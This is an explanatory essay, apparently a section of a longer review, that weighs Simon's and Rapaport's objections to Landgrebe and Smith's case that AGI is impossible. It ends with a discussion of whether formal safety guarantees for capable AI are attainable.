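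The first part of this answer is somewhat persuasive. The history of life shows that intelligence can arise without a model, but not that it can arise in a computer or within a reasonable time, and artificial evolution has so far produced nothing like an animal. The second part assumes that people need a model of evolution before they can use it. Long before anyone knew about genes, shepherds produced herding dogs by breeding the dogs that worked best. But they started with animals that were already intelligent, which is much easier than starting with silicon.

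Landgrebe and Smith could say that engineers need a model even though natural selection and shepherds don't. They would then have to explain why trial and error can't work for engineers, who can keep records and run millions of tests. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough. It's true that no ladder can be long enough, but a rocket can get there. The ladder is a complete model of the brain, and training might be the rocket, although nobody has yet shown that training can produce general intelligence.

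### Simon's dilemma about coping

The remaining case is people themselves. In his 2024 paper Simon sets out the argument from coping in four steps:

1. There are complex systems that nobody can adequately and synoptically model on a computer.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope if and only if we have such models of some of these systems in our surroundings.
4. So our brains are not computers.

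Simon argues that no single meaning of "cope" supports both step 2 and step 3. If it means doing as well as we would with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then we don't cope. Nobody can tell whether it will be raining on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so we pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and people accidentally alienate their friends and elect con-men.

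If "cope" just means getting by as well as people actually do, step 2 is true but we have no good reason to accept step 3. Simon cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people often rely on rules of thumb that generally work but sometimes mislead them. A computer can follow such rules too. People also make their surroundings easier to manage, for example by writing things down so they don't have to remember them.

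Some devices work without any forecast. James Watt's governor for the steam engine has two weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine down. It keeps the speed fairly steady even when nobody knows how the load will change. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to show how a mind might work without computing, but Simon points out that Landgrebe and Smith would have to call it a logic system, because engineers have relied on it in real engines.

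Landgrebe and Smith accept that people sometimes cope with a complex system by using a simple approximation. They agreed in 2024 that a doctor does this when recognising seasonal flu from the look of one patient's throat. But they said such simplifications are hard to find and exist for only a tiny share of the complex systems around us.

Simon also doubts that complexity alone explains how people cope. A hurricane is complex and chaotic, but it doesn't last long. He argues that it is very hard to name a human intellectual ability that computation couldn't support at least as well as any alternative anyone can describe, though he doesn't claim to have shown that machines will cope as well as people. His argument puts the burden of proof on Landgrebe and Smith, who could answer that brains may work in a way nobody can yet describe.

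### What the authors now say about coping

In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith said they had not made this argument in their book. They agreed that it has a flaw and left Simon to fix it. They also objected to his idea of a human environmental niche, saying that human intelligence can deal with any subject, place or time. But the dilemma doesn't depend on a niche, since it concerns how well people cope in *any* environment. Landgrebe and Smith also called steps 1 and 3 false, which was presumably a slip, since step 1 is a weaker version of their own B2.

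According to the same reply, people have evolved to cope with surroundings full of overlapping, changing complex systems, and nobody can engineer a machine that could look after young children in a playground or answer a heckler wittily. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith said that the brain can respond adequately, and without preparation, to non-ergodic processes that nobody can model mathematically. They have therefore disowned Simon's version of the argument but still hold a strong form of its second step.

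If nobody can model a process mathematically, but the brain still responds to it adequately, then an adequate response doesn't require a mathematical model of the process. So the lack of such a model can't be what stops a machine from responding adequately, which is a problem for the book's case against machines.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a machine can only run mathematical models, so the brain must respond in some way that a machine can't share. But then they need to show that nobody can model the response, which may be much simpler than the process. A process can be hard to predict and still be fairly easy to respond to. For example, a fielder running to catch a high ball on a windy day doesn't have to calculate its path. She can watch the ball and adjust her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays roughly constant, which will bring her to where it comes down. Nobody knows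 a comparable rule for answering hecklers, so the example doesn't show that a machine could do that.

Landgrebe and Smith's materialism also makes it harder for them to say that the brain responds in a way no machine could. They hold that the brain obeys the same physical laws as everything else, and in their 2026 paper they don't claim that its dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them. They also say in that paper that processes we can't model mathematically "are not computable". These positions are consistent only if "not computable" means that nobody can obtain the program. On that reading, the brain's success is evidence only of a response that nobody has managed to write as a program, not of one that computation could never produce.

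### A weaker claim about guarantees

Landgrebe and Smith give good reasons to doubt that anyone can work out in advance, from equations, everything a machine will do in an open environment. The anonymous reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggests that this is the book's real lesson, and that complexity prevents people from *aligning* AI (making it reliably do what they want) but not from building it. The reviewer adds that no one will ever be able to prove mathematically that intelligent systems will behave safely. Landgrebe and Smith's demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a proof fits this claim better than it fits the claim that AGI is impossible.

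Alignment is not the same as a formal guarantee, however. Hospitals trust surgeons because of exams and supervised practice, and a machine might be safe enough without a proof. "Forever" also goes beyond the evidence, because engineers can already prove some things about some programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification, assuming the hardware and a few other components work correctly. Such a proof requires an exact specification, and nobody has one for looking after children in a playground.

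The claim about guarantees doesn't rule out anything we know exists. Car brakes, brains and surgeons all work without a proof that they will perform well in every situation. But the claim is less comforting than the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, because it allows for a very capable machine that nobody can prove to be safe.
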